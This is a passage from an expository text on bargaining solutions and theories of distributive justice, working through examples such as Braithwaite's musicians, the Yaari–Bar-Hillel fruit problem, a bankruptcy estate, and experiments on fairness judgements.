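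Braithwaite took his next step from an arbitration scheme of Raiffa's. He multiplied Matthew's utilities by 6/5 and subtracted them from Luke's to get Luke's relative advantage in each outcome. If the men fought only over this difference, each would do better to play whatever the other did, so both would play and Matthew would be ahead by 2/15. The arbitrator keeps that lead fixed and makes both men as well off as possible, which happens when Luke plays alone on 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew plays alone on the other 26. Each man then gains 30/43 of a unit compared with both playing at once. Braithwaite's rule therefore equalises gains, as the egalitarian solution does, once the utilities are rescaled in his way.

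Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt but doubted his choice of unit. Braithwaite had defended it mostly with arguments about the geometry of a parabola, and Suppes thought it unclear that two quarrelling musicians would accept an arbitrator's advice on those grounds. He wanted the unit to follow from simpler principles that did not just assume it.

But a different unit would not remove Matthew's advantage. The table below shows Luke's share of the evenings under four rules, first if both men play when talks fail and then if neither does. In the second column of results, the utilities are the same but the disagreement point moves from (0, 1/9) to (1/6, 0).

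| Rule | Luke's share if both play without an agreement | Luke's share if neither plays without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/14 (7%) | 13/42 (31%) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4/11 (36%) | 27/62 (44%) |
| Equal gains, utilities as listed | 7/23 (30%) | 12/23 (52%) |
| Equal gains, Braithwaite's unit | 17/43 (40%) | 26/43 (60%) |

If silence is the starting point, Luke gets more under every rule, and Braithwaite's own method reverses his recommendation, giving Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. The men's tastes and the musical evenings open to them are the same in both columns. A house rule requiring quiet unless both agree would be enough to move the tenants from one column to the other.

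It is also not obvious that both men would play if talks failed. Each would rather listen to the other than play over him, since listening gives Luke 1/2 instead of 0 and Matthew 2/9 instead of 1/9. Carrying out a threat to play at the same time would therefore hurt both men. The two men's rankings of noise and silence suggest that it would hurt Luke more, so the threat works in Matthew's favour.

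### Rawls's objection

Rawls changes the instruments to show what he thinks is wrong with this. Suppose Matthew is a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew can drum every evening without an agreement and has nothing to gain from one. A rule that leaves nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement would therefore let him drum whenever he likes. Luke, who cannot play his sonatas over the drums, would get only what Matthew doesn't want, and Rawls writes that "clearly something has gone wrong."

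Rawls finds that Braithwaite's theory lacks a morally acceptable starting point, or status quo, which Rawls requires of any such theory. Braithwaite took the men's circumstances and preferences as given, so his method passes on whatever advantages they contain. Rawls cites similar objections that the philosopher J. R. Lucas made to Braithwaite in 1959 and the economist Amartya Sen made to Nash's solution in 1970.

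Rawls also argues more generally that a conception of justice must rank conflicting claims, but that the basis of the ranking matters. Trial by combat ranks claims too, since somebody wins, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. The ranking must therefore rest on relevant features of people and their situations that do not depend on their social position or power to intimidate. Threat advantage fails this condition even when it yields a definite division.

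A defender of Braithwaite could answer that Matthew's tolerance of noise is a fact about his wellbeing, and that a fair division should take such facts into account. But it is disputable which way they should count. If noise hurts Luke more, an arbitrator concerned with harm has a reason to give him more protection, whereas under the bargaining solutions the same sensitivity is a reason to give him fewer evenings.

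Rawls's remedy is the original position, an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their class, talents, strength or tastes, or even how much they dislike risk. His theory still has a no-agreement point, which he calls general egoism, where everyone does as they please. But since nobody knows whether they would be strong or weak in that state, nobody can use it to demand better terms.

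The objection is strongest when a theory applies bargaining to a whole society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a theory leaves very little room for redistribution if the disagreement point reflects people's relative strength in a state of nature. It cites the philosopher Brian Barry, who called the result "justice as mutual advantage". In the example of Anna and Ben, if Anna could obtain the whole $100 alone, the formula would give Ben nothing, however badly he needed the money.

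### Three starting points for the fruit

The starting point affects the result in the fruit problem even though nobody threatens anyone. In the 50 mg version, Jones gets the following numbers of grapefruit from the three starting points Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered. Smith gets the remaining grapefruit and all the avocados.

| If the men do not agree | Disagreement point (mg) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
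|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets any fruit | (0, 0) | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Each gets half of everything | (600, 600) | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Each gets only what is useless to the other | (0, 600) | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If bargaining starts from an equal split, Jones has six grapefruit and could get at most six more by trading. Smith could gain at most 300 milligrams, by receiving all the avocados while Jones kept his 600 milligrams. If Jones gets nine grapefruit, each man gets half of his largest possible gain, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him nine. The Nash product, (100g − 600)(600 − 50g), where g is the number of grapefruit Jones gets, is also largest at nine.

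Changing the starting point from nothing to an equal split gives Jones three fewer grapefruit under the Nash solution but one more under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The egalitarian solution stays the same because an equal split of the fruit happens to give both men 600 milligrams in this version. It changes when Smith starts with the avocados, because equal gains then preserve his lead of 600 milligrams.

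The story of the fruit doesn't determine which of these rows to use. Starting from nothing treats the shipment as unowned until both men sign. An equal split treats them as equal owners, each entitled to leave with half. The last row gives Smith a prior claim to the avocados because only he can use them. Each choice is a judgement about what the men may claim before they bargain, which is one of the questions a theory of justice is supposed to answer.

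Choosing equality as the starting point still leaves open what to make equal. In the 20 mg version, an equal split of the fruit gives Jones 600 milligrams and Smith 240. Bargaining from there, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give Jones 900 and Smith 300, while the egalitarian solution gives them 700 and 340. If the men start instead from the division that gives them 400 milligrams each, no solution changes it because it is already efficient, so the moral choice of a starting point alone determines the outcome.

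### Gauthier's correction

The philosopher David Gauthier tries to fix the starting point while keeping the idea that justice comes from a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he treats moral principles as terms that rational people would agree on under idealised conditions, and argues that they would also have reason to keep those terms. Before the bargaining starts, he applies a proviso that forbids people to better their position by worsening someone else's, so advantages gained that way do not count towards the disagreement point.

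With this correction, Anna's threat to destroy Ben's savings no longer counts, so the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and the two split the $100 equally. If she frightened away customers who would have offered Ben the same $40, the corrected point is (40, 40), and the split is again equal. The correction also supports Gauthier's claim about keeping agreements, because someone who accepts $30 only under a threat has little reason to honour the deal once the threat has gone.

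Gauthier then divides the gains by minimax relative concession. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its largest possible gain that it gives up, and the rule makes the largest concession as small as possible. If Anna gets $70 with a legitimate $40 to fall back on, she and Ben each give up half of a possible $60 gain. If she got $80, she would give up a third and Ben two thirds, so the largest concession would rise from half to two thirds. For two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Gauthier showed in 1985 that the two rules can differ for three or more parties, because his does not require everyone's fraction to be equal.

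The proviso removes the worst part of Rawls's worry, which is coercion, but it doesn't address luck. An offer from Anna's uncle worsens nobody's position, so it stays in the disagreement point and she still gets $70. Anyone who thinks family connections should not affect what people receive will need a further principle. It is also not always clear who is harming whom, since Matthew spoils Luke's free hour by playing the trumpet and Luke would spoil Matthew's by demanding silence. Nobody can apply the proviso to them until someone decides whether tenants have a right to play or a right to quiet.

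Choosing a dividing rule also involves moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two properties that matter for a lasting social contract. A rule is population monotone if the arrival or departure of members never makes some of the remaining people gain while others lose. It is reapplication stable if a subgroup can apply the rule again to what its members received without leaving any of them worse off. Gauthier's rule has only the first property, and the Nash solution has only the second. A contract based on the Nash solution may therefore need less renegotiation as society changes, but it can leave people worse off when there is more to bargain over.

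Some philosophers add a guarantee to the rule itself. Michael Moehler refines the Nash solution so that everyone's payoff meets a minimum threshold, which would protect a person with almost no bargaining power. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and an account of what people need is a natural basis for that choice.

### Mariotti's test of swapped positions

In *Fair Bargains*, Marco Mariotti defends the Nash solution without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that critics have attacked most. He replaces it with the Suppes-Sen principle, which rules out an agreement if another feasible one would give both parties more, either as it stands or after their gains are swapped. He proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that always satisfies this principle.

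The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does fail in an example of his, given here with both parties' utilities multiplied by 80 to avoid fractions. The parties start from (0, 0), and the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 80), (50, 80) and (90, 0). The ideal point is (90, 80), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement is about (62.3, 55.4). But the parties could have reached (58, 64), which becomes (64, 58) when their positions are swapped, and that is higher than the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement for both. The Nash solution picks (50, 80), and no feasible pair is higher than that for both parties after swapping.

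One half of the proof follows from the fact that swapping two numbers does not change their product. If a swapped pair were higher than the Nash agreement in both places, its product would be higher too, which is impossible because the Nash agreement has the largest product.

The other half shows that any other scale-invariant solution can be made to fail by changing the units. In the 20 mg version of the fruit problem, with both men starting from nothing, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (800, 320) and the Nash solution gives (1200, 240). Suppose that a milligram does Smith 3.5 times as much good as it does Jones. Multiplying Smith's payoffs by 3.5 changes the two agreements to (800, 1120) and (1200, 840). Swapping the two men's payoffs in the second agreement gives (840, 1200), which is better for both men than the first. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still selects the first agreement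 because its choice doesn't depend on the units.

Mariotti's argument depends on the view that there are facts about whether one person gains more than another, but that an arbitrator may be unable to discover them. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster and the economist John Roemer, who compare such facts with whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Such an arbitrator wants to make a choice that would not prove unfair if the facts became known. The Nash solution meets this aim because it passes the test whatever the true units are.

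This result is substantial, but it protects against only a narrow kind of unfairness. In the 20 mg version, (1200, 240) passes the test even if a milligram does both men equal good, in which case Jones gets five times as much as Smith. The egalitarian agreement, (400, 400), also passes. If the arbitrator knows how the men's gains compare, the test does not settle which of these divisions to choose, and the reason for ignoring the units no longer applies.

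The test also takes the disagreement point for granted. When Anna gets $70 and Ben $30, their gains are $30 each, so swapping the gains changes nothing and the division passes. It would pass even if the 70/30 split came from her threat to Ben's savings. Mariotti says explicitly that his defence applies only where the disagreement point may properly count, the arbitrator has utilities that measure more than rankings, and utilities alone are enough to decide the matter. He believes that these conditions can be justified in general but doesn't argue for it, and claims only that some situations meet them. His theorem can't be used to determine whether a given dispute meets them.

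### Binmore's separation of bargaining from fairness

The game theorist Ken Binmore avoids the objection by denying that Nash's axioms were ever about fairness. In a 1992 passage quoted in *Fair Bargains*, he says that some authors misunderstand Nash's motives when they read the axioms as criteria for fair arbitration, and that other bargaining solutions with different axioms do make sense for that purpose. Mariotti agrees with him about the axioms but thinks one can defend Nash's solution as fair on other grounds.

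Binmore reads the Nash solution as a forecast, so its sensitivity to threat advantage is not a flaw. If Anna can get $40 elsewhere, a forecast that ignored her outside offer would be a bad one. The same is true of a threat to Ben's savings, provided that Ben believes it. This reading protects the Nash solution from Rawls's objection by giving up the claim he attacked, that the solution is just. The forecast may still matter to someone who cares about justice, but only because it shows what pressure a just arrangement would face, since a division that gives a powerful party much less than it could extract may not last.

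Binmore built a theory of the social contract on game theory in two volumes published in 1994 and 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed there that the proportional solution is equivalent to Aristotle's principle of distributive justice. The proportional solution gives the parties gains in a fixed ratio, and the egalitarian solution is the special case in which the ratio is one to one. If Ben's claim counts for twice as much as Anna's, he gains $40 and she gains $20, bringing her total to $60. The ratio has to be supplied before the gains can be calculated, and justifying two to one over one to one requires an account of what makes one person's claim stronger than another's, such as greater need or effort.

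## Need, desert and equality as rules of division

Clara and Dan run a market garden and work equal hours on two similar plots. Hail destroys two thirds of Dan's crop and misses Clara's, so her plot brings in $75 and his $25. Clara needs $40 to live on until the next harvest. Dan, who has to buy medicine, needs $60. The main moral accounts use different facts from this case to divide the $100.

Equal division gives Clara and Dan $50 each. Division in proportion to effort does the same, because they worked the same hours. Division in proportion to contribution gives Clara $75 and Dan $25, and division in proportion to need gives Clara $40 and Dan $60. Any of these rules could supply the ratio that Binmore's proportional solution requires.

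According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, principles of justice differ in what they distribute, who receives it, and on what basis. Here two people are dividing money, so only the basis varies. The table shows Clara's and Dan's shares of $100 when one fact changes.

| Rule | As described | Clara works 12 hours and Dan 8 | Hail hits both plots equally and each brings in $50 | Dan recovers and both need $40 |
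|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Proportion to effort | 50/50 | 60/40 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Proportion to contribution | 75/25 | 75/25 | 50/50 | 75/25 |
| Proportion to need | 40/60 | 40/60 | 40/60 | 50/50 |

### Need

Karl Marx popularised the slogan "to each according to his needs" in 1875, as the rule for a future communist society. The slogan fits two rules. One brings everyone up to a threshold before money goes to anything else, and the other gives everyone the same fraction of what they need. The two rules agree for Clara and Dan because their needs add up to exactly $100. If Clara needed only $20, the threshold rule would give her $20 and Dan $60, leaving $20 that neither needs. The equal-fraction rule would give her $25 and him $75.

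The rules also differ when there is too little money. If Clara needed $30 and Dan $90, equal fractions would give them $25 and $75, or five sixths of what each needs. A rule that gets as many people as possible over the threshold would give either Clara her full $30 and Dan $70, or Dan his full $90 and Clara $10. If both are buying medicine that works only when the patient finishes the course, completing one course is better than leaving two unfinished. If they are buying food, sharing the shortage is probably better.

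In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a sufficiency view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as giving priority only to people below a certain threshold. On this view, according to the entry, a measure of poverty might capture everything that matters about a society's welfare.

A serious objection to dividing by need is that one person's misfortune can use up everything. If Dan's medicine became so expensive that he needed $95, meeting his needs in full would leave Clara with $5, although she did half the work. Defenders can reply that Clara has needs too. If she still needs $40, meeting the same fraction of each person's needs would give her about $30 and Dan about $70. Defenders can also set the threshold at a decent minimum instead of full health. But Clara's work still doesn't count under either reply, so anyone who thinks work matters needs a second principle.

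### Desert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses desert as a relation between a person, what the person deserves, and the basis for deserving it. If Dan deserves half the money because he did half the work, his work is the basis. When two people divide a total and each person's basis is a number bᵢ, the usual rule gives person i the fraction bᵢ/(b₁ + b₂). *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) credits this proportional rule to Aristotle. The rule does not determine whether bᵢ should measure contribution or effort.

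The case for dividing by contribution is that customers pay for vegetables, not hours. If Dan had spent his time weeding a bare field, he would have worked as hard as Clara but produced nothing, and it is not obvious that she would owe him half her takings. Output is also easier to measure than effort, which a lazy worker can fake.

The case for rewarding effort is that Dan did everything Clara did and the weather caused the whole $50 gap. Talent raises a similar problem, since a naturally quick worker gets more done in an hour without trying harder. A middle position is to pay people for what their work could reasonably have been expected to produce. Dan would then get half after the hail, because his plot would normally have matched Clara's, but he would get nothing for weeding the bare field.

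Rawls raised an objection that applies to both bases. He argued that nobody deserves their natural talents or starting place in society, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends on upbringing. Wu (2022) tries to restore the link between desert and justice in a doctoral thesis, and lists undeserved talents and starting places among the main reasons many contemporary philosophers avoid the concept of desert.

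A common reply is that people can deserve something without deserving what their claim to it is based on. For example, a runner can deserve a medal without having deserved the lungs that helped her win. This reply works better for medals than for incomes, because race organisers have already decided to reward speed, while people arguing about justice are still deciding what an economy should reward.

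Rawls's objection is also fairly narrow. According to Crooked Timber's *Rawls against desert* (2004), a post on an academic blog, he was asking whether talented people's interests should count for more when a society chooses its scheme of cooperation, not whether they may earn more within it. If Clara and Dan had agreed beforehand that each would keep the takings from their own plot, his argument would not by itself invalidate the agreement. It would only prevent Clara from defending it on the ground that better gardeners' interests count for more. The post also attributes to Rawls the practical objection that people who reasonably disagree about what is valuable are unlikely to settle on a workable public standard of who deserves what.

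The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended Rawls with a different argument, which Hurka (2014) answers in *Desert*. Scheffler holds that what someone deserves depends only on facts about that person. He argues that this suits criminal punishment but not the division of resources, because a just share also depends on facts about other people. Hurka treats desert as holistic as well as individualistic, so it can depend on facts about other people too. The proportional rule supports him. It gives Clara a share equal to her hours divided by the total hours, so if Dan works longer and the takings stay the same, she deserves less money although nothing about her has changed.

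Libertarians can give Clara her $75 without claiming that she deserves it. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people are entitled to whatever they acquire by just means. If the crop on Clara's plot was hers, Dan's bad luck gives him no right to any of it. The obvious objection is that whether Dan can afford his medicine then depends on the weather. Nozick answered that taxing someone's earnings to help others is like forcing that person to work for them. This is a strong argument against taking what belongs to Clara, but it protects the full $75 only if all of it was hers.

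### Equality

Parfit's levelling-down objection is the best-known argument against valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose a second storm hits Clara's plot and leaves her with $25 as well. Nobody gains, but the two are now equal, so anyone who thinks equality is good in itself must call this an improvement in one respect. An egalitarian can reply that the storm was still bad overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reply does not answer the objection, which concerns the reasons behind a judgement as well as the verdict.

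Parfit proposed the priority view as an alternative, on which a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. One way to quantify this is to add the square roots of people's incomes. The second storm lowers that sum from about 13.7 to 10, so on this view it is only a loss. When a fixed $100 is divided, a split of $50 each still gives the highest sum. Unlike Frankfurt's view, the priority view has no threshold at which a person's priority suddenly ends.

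Equal money can leave people unequal in other ways. With $50 each, Clara has $10 more than she needs and Dan has $10 less than he needs. An egalitarian who cares about how people's lives go may want to equalise welfare rather than money. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1981 that someone who cultivates a taste for expensive food would then have a claim to extra money. He proposed that people should have equal resources and take responsibility for their own tastes.

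Dworkin illustrated this with an auction in which shipwrecked people use equal numbers of clamshells to bid for an island's goods. A similar auction gives a definite answer to the fruit problem. If Jones and Smith have equal budgets, grapefruit and avocados must cost the same. If grapefruit cost more, Smith would buy only avocados and would want more than the 12 available. If they cost less, nobody would buy avocados. At equal prices each man can afford 12 pieces, so Jones buys all the grapefruit and Smith gets all the avocados. The Nash solution gives the same division when both men start from nothing.

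The auction gives the same division in both versions of the problem. In the 20 mg version, Jones gets 1200 milligrams and Smith gets 240, yet neither would gain by swapping. Equal purchasing power doesn't compensate Smith for how poorly his body uses whatever he buys. Dworkin responded to this kind of problem by treating disabilities as a lack of resources. He would compensate people by the amount for which they would have insured themselves if everyone had faced the same risk of disability. His theory therefore depends on a distinction between needs and tastes that can't be drawn from the milligram figures alone.

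Another form of equality concerns opportunities. If the hail was just as likely to hit Clara's plot, she and Dan had equal prospects before the storm, and some would therefore accept $75 and $25 as fair. Others want to compensate people for bad luck after it happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes liberal theories in general as laissez-faire with compensation for factors that the theory considers morally arbitrary. It may be hard to decide which factors are arbitrary. If Clara and Dan could both have bought hail insurance and Dan chose not to, his loss results partly from his choice. Critics say it would be harsh to let him go without medicine for that reason. Defenders can guarantee everyone a minimum and apply the rule only above it, although the division then depends partly on need again.

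Maximin does not require equality. It selects the division that is best for the worst-off party. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Rawls ranked equal liberties first, fair opportunities second, and improving the economic position of the poor third.

When the total is fixed at $100, maximin gives Clara and Dan $50 each. It can allow inequality when the division affects how much people produce. Suppose Dan cannot work and lives on a tax on Clara's earnings. If a 40 percent tax leads her to earn $80, she keeps $48 and he gets $32. If a 60 percent tax leads her to earn only $50, she keeps $20 and he gets $30. Under maximin, the lower tax is better because it leaves the worst-off person with $32 rather than $20.

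John Harsanyi objected that absolute priority for the worst-off would have extreme consequences, possibly including civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often used maximin to design income taxes without extreme results, because incentives protect the rich as they protect Clara here. They concede that maximin might have extreme consequences in other policy areas.

The reply does not answer Harsanyi's more basic complaint that people usually accept some trade-off between groups. Maximin ranks $50 each above $1,000 for Clara and $49 for Dan, whereas the square-root version of the priority view ranks the second division higher. Some egalitarians object to maximin because it sets no limit on how rich Clara may become as long as Dan benefits. *The value of equality* (Tungodden, 2003) reviews the claim that leximin, the refined form of Rawls's principle, is not egalitarian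 at all.

### The rules that experimenters use

To test whether people follow these ideas, experimenters need rules that predict exact amounts. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) studied fairness in situations involving production and compared strict egalitarianism, libertarianism and liberal egalitarianism. Suppose each person i chooses an input xᵢ, such as an amount of work, and luck or the experimenter sets the return pᵢ on each unit. The person's output is qᵢ = pᵢxᵢ, and the two outputs add up to a total of Y. Person i's fair share is then:

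- **Strict egalitarian:** Y/2.
- **Libertarian:** qᵢ.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** Y × xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂).

The last formula matches what Konow (1996) called the accountability principle in *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness*. The principle requires shares to vary in proportion to the relevant factors a person can influence, such as work effort, but not with factors the person cannot reasonably influence, such as a physical handicap.

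Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, tested the principle by paying people to prepare letters for mailing. In one treatment, everyone prepared ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited some people with more money per letter than their partners. The credits ranged from 25 to 75 cents and always averaged 50 cents within a pair. In the other treatment, everyone earned 50 cents per letter and prepared as many as they could in five minutes. The table shows one possible pair from each treatment, followed by a pair whose members differ in both the number of letters they prepared and their credit per letter, which neither treatment included.

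| Letters and credit per letter | Amounts earned | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 75¢ and 10 at 25¢ | $7.50 and $2.50 | $5.00 / $5.00 | $7.50 / $2.50 | $5.00 / $5.00 |
| 12 at 50¢ and 8 at 50¢ | $6.00 and $4.00 | $5.00 / $5.00 | $6.00 / $4.00 | $6.00 / $4.00 |
| 12 at 25¢ and 8 at 75¢ | $3.00 and $6.00 | $4.50 / $4.50 | $3.00 / $6.00 | $5.40 / $3.60 |

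Konow then asked people with no stake in the money to divide it between the two workers. When only the credits differed, 87.5 percent of them gave each worker exactly half. When the number of letters differed, the average division closely followed the number each worker had prepared, but only 45.8 percent of the dividers matched it exactly. Konow suspected that some people avoided the obvious answer because the form already listed how much each worker had earned. When a new form gave only the total earnings, exact matches rose to 79.2 percent.

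A strict egalitarian would also have given half in the first treatment, and a libertarian would also have followed the number of letters in the second. Only the liberal egalitarian rule predicts the majority's choice in both treatments. Unless the two groups of dividers differed greatly, few of them can have been strict egalitarians or libertarians.

By contrast, people dividing money between themselves and a partner kept an average of 59 percent when only the credits differed. Konow then asked the same people to divide money between two strangers, and they gave an average of 56 percent to the stranger whose position matched their own. He infers that they had deceived themselves into believing the larger share was fair. The amount someone keeps is therefore weak evidence of the fairness rule they hold.

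Support for the principle also depends on the task. *The Acceptability of Accountability* describes an experiment in which people allocated funds to their society and could compensate others for bad luck, low effort, or both. The experiment tested acceptance of the principle itself rather than asking about particular rewards, and only a minority supported it.

More recent experiments often sort people into egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), 271 business students at Cornell University decided how much to pay pairs of workers. The winner of each pair began with $6 and the loser with nothing. The winner had either completed more of an encryption task or won a coin toss. An egalitarian divides the money equally in both cases, and a libertarian leaves it with the winner in both. A meritocrat divides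 it equally after a coin toss but lets the winner have more after the encryption task.

The researchers estimated that 9.9 percent of the students were egalitarians, 23.2 percent libertarians and 22.6 percent meritocrats. The remaining 44.3 percent fitted none of the three. Many of them took more from lucky winners than from better workers, but still let the lucky winners keep some of their advantage. The students also accepted more inequality when the loser gained only 50 cents for each dollar the winner gave up, a loss that none of the three ideals takes into account.

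A meritocrat in this classification differs slightly from a liberal egalitarian. The students knew who had completed more of the task, but not whether that person had tried harder or was naturally quicker. Konow's more general theory would adjust for such differences in ability, but his letter experiment did not measure them.

### Clara and Dan as bargainers

Suppose Clara and Dan bargain over the $100, which is in the bank, and both value money linearly. If the bank releases nothing until both sign, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and all three solutions give them $50 each. If each can withdraw the takings from their own plot, the disagreement point is (75, 25). These amounts add up to $100, so there is nothing left to bargain over, and Clara gets $75 under every solution. If each can withdraw half of those takings, they split the remaining $50 equally, so Clara gets $62.50 and Dan gets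 $37.50.

The first result matches equal shares and the effort rule, and the second matches the contribution rule. But the bargaining solutions do not track effort or contribution. If Dan had worked twice as long as Clara for the same crop, the effort rule would give him about $67. The bargaining solutions would still give him $50 if the bank held all the money and $25 if each of them could withdraw their own takings. Dan's need for medicine can affect the result only by changing how much he values money, and it may then reduce his share, as poverty reduced Ben's.

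### Building claims into the bargaining problem

Someone who wants a bargaining solution to respect moral claims can put them into the problem before applying the solution. The standard economic model for this is the claims problem, which Barry O'Neill introduced in 1982. As Thomson defines it, several people have claims on an endowment that is too small to satisfy them all. A rule must divide the whole endowment, giving each person no less than zero and no more than their claim. The usual example is a bankrupt estate, but the claims could also be needs or contributions.

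Suppose two creditors claim $30 and $90 from an estate of $100. Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, turned such problems into bargaining problems and showed that well-known bargaining solutions then reproduce old division rules. One way to model this example is to cap each creditor's share at the amount claimed and give both nothing if they fail to agree. The feasible set then contains every pair (x, y) with x at most 30, y at most 90, and x + y at most 100.

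The Nash solution maximises xy. Along the line x + y = 100, this product rises as the first creditor's share x increases to $50, but x is capped at $30, so the solution is (30, 70). The constrained equal awards rule, which Thomson traces to the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides, gives the same division. It pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim.

The ideal point for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (30, 90). If each creditor gets the same fraction t of their ideal, the estate runs out when 30t + 90t = 100, so t is five sixths and the solution is (25, 75), which is also the proportional division. The two would differ if one claim exceeded the whole estate. If the second creditor claimed $150, the ideal point would be (30, 100), since nobody can receive more than the estate contains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would then give the first creditor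 about $23, and a proportional division would give about $17.

The egalitarian solution gives each creditor $30 and leaves $40 unused. Leximin gives the remaining $40 to the second creditor, so it produces the same division as the Nash solution.

Other traditional rules share out the losses. The estate is $20 short, so if each creditor loses $10, they get $20 and $80. In this example the Talmud's contested garment rule, also called concede-and-divide, gives the same result. The first creditor claims only $30 and so concedes $70 to the second, and the second concedes $10 to the first. They then split the disputed $20 equally. One can get this division from a bargaining solution by moving the disagreement point to the conceded amounts, (10, 70).

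| How the claims of $30 and $90 enter | Solution | Division |
|---|---|---|
| They do not enter | All three | (50, 50) |
| As caps, starting from nothing | Nash | (30, 70) |
| As caps, starting from nothing | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (25, 75) |
| As caps, starting from the conceded amounts | All three | (20, 80) |

The best division depends on what the claims of $30 and $90 represent, so the amounts alone do not determine it. If the claims are needs, the Nash division meets the smaller need in full and leaves the other person $20 short, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky division meets five sixths of each. If they are contributions to a joint project that lost money, proportional shares give everyone the same return on each dollar.

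Someone also has to check the claims. If the first creditor could claim $60 without proof, their payment would rise from $25 to $40 under the proportional rule and from $30 to $50 under equal awards. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes a 2012 result for a broad class of rules. If people can freely claim any amount up to a common limit, everyone ends up with an equal share, or with the limit if that is smaller, whichever of these rules is used.

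In one model, creditors must pay to support their claims. Under the contested garment rule, each extra dollar that a creditor claims from an insufficient estate raises the payment by 50 cents. A creditor will therefore claim the full amount owed if proving a true dollar costs no more than 50 cents, and will not exaggerate if supporting a false dollar costs at least that much. The proportional rule guarantees honesty only if proving a true claim is free and supporting a false dollar costs at least a dollar. Rules that divide by need or effort face a similar problem, because people can exaggerate their illnesses and their hours.

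One can also introduce moral claims by giving the parties unequal weights. In the weighted Nash solution, p can stand for the strength of the first party's claim instead of its bargaining power. If the parties start from nothing, value money linearly and divide $100, the first party gets 100p dollars. A weight of 0.75 for Clara gives her the $75 she would get under the contribution rule, and 0.4 gives her the $40 she would get under the need rule. Varying p can produce any efficient division in which both parties get something.

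Weights can also be combined with caps. Lee's *A bargaining approach to bankruptcy problems* equates the weighted Nash solution with a constrained weighted award rule, which divides money in proportion to the weights until someone reaches their claim. In the creditor example, a weight of one quarter for the first creditor gives the proportional division, (25, 75), and one fifth gives (20, 80). Weights have no effect when the disagreement point leaves nothing to gain. If Clara and Dan can each withdraw the takings from their own plots, Dan gets $25 whatever his weight.

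A weight chosen for one case has consequences in others, so a weighted solution does more than restate the original division. If Jones has a weight of 0.4 in the fruit problem and both men start from nothing, he gets 9.6 grapefruit. But the only reason to give Clara a weight of 0.4 in the garden is that she needs $40 and Dan needs $60, so the weight expresses a judgement about need without independently supporting it. The same is true of a cap based on what someone produced, or a starting point based on what someone owns. In each case, the bargaining solution calculates a division that the moral theory determines.

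Choosing among the three solutions also requires a moral theory. *Distributive Justice in Bargaining Problems* (Yoshihara 2007) compares them using several principles of justice. The egalitarian solution best satisfies the principles of equal treatment and solidarity. When people divide what an economy produces, the Nash solution best satisfies a principle of responsibility and compensation, which resembles liberal egalitarianism.

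## The same utilities with different reasons behind them

Two division problems can share the same utility numbers for different reasons. The numbers may measure vitamins that Jones and Smith need in one problem and how much they like fruit in the other. A bargaining solution gives the same answer in both cases. Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested whether people also give the same answer by presenting separate groups with the same numbers but different stories.

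### How the survey worked

Most respondents were applying to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, and most were native-born Israelis aged 18 to 23. Each applicant got one division problem at the end of the entrance examination and had five minutes to mark the most just division. The form listed five divisions and left room to write in another, but hardly anyone did. In the vitamin problems, the form also showed how many milligrams each man would get, so respondents had little to calculate.

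An examination may encourage people to look for a correct answer instead of consulting their sense of justice. Yaari and Bar-Hillel raise this worry, but they got similar answers from lecture audiences who volunteered in a relaxed setting.

### Needs and tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel matched the 20 mg version of the fruit problem with one about taste. Jones likes grapefruit and will buy any number of them at up to $1.00 a pound, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will buy either at up to $0.20 a pound. The men are in the same income-tax bracket, so a difference in wealth probably doesn't explain why Jones will pay more for grapefruit. If these prices in cents serve as utilities, they are 100 and 20, the same as the milligrams in the vitamin version.

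The table shows which division each group chose. Smith gets whatever Jones does not.

| Jones gets | Rule that selects this division, starting from nothing | Needs (146 people) | Tastes (102 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | Equal shares of each fruit | 4% | 12% |
| 4 grapefruit | Egalitarian, maximin | 82% | 6% |
| 6 grapefruit | None of the three solutions | 4% | 7% |
| 8 grapefruit | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7% | 28% |
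| 12 grapefruit | Nash, utilitarian | 3% | 47% |

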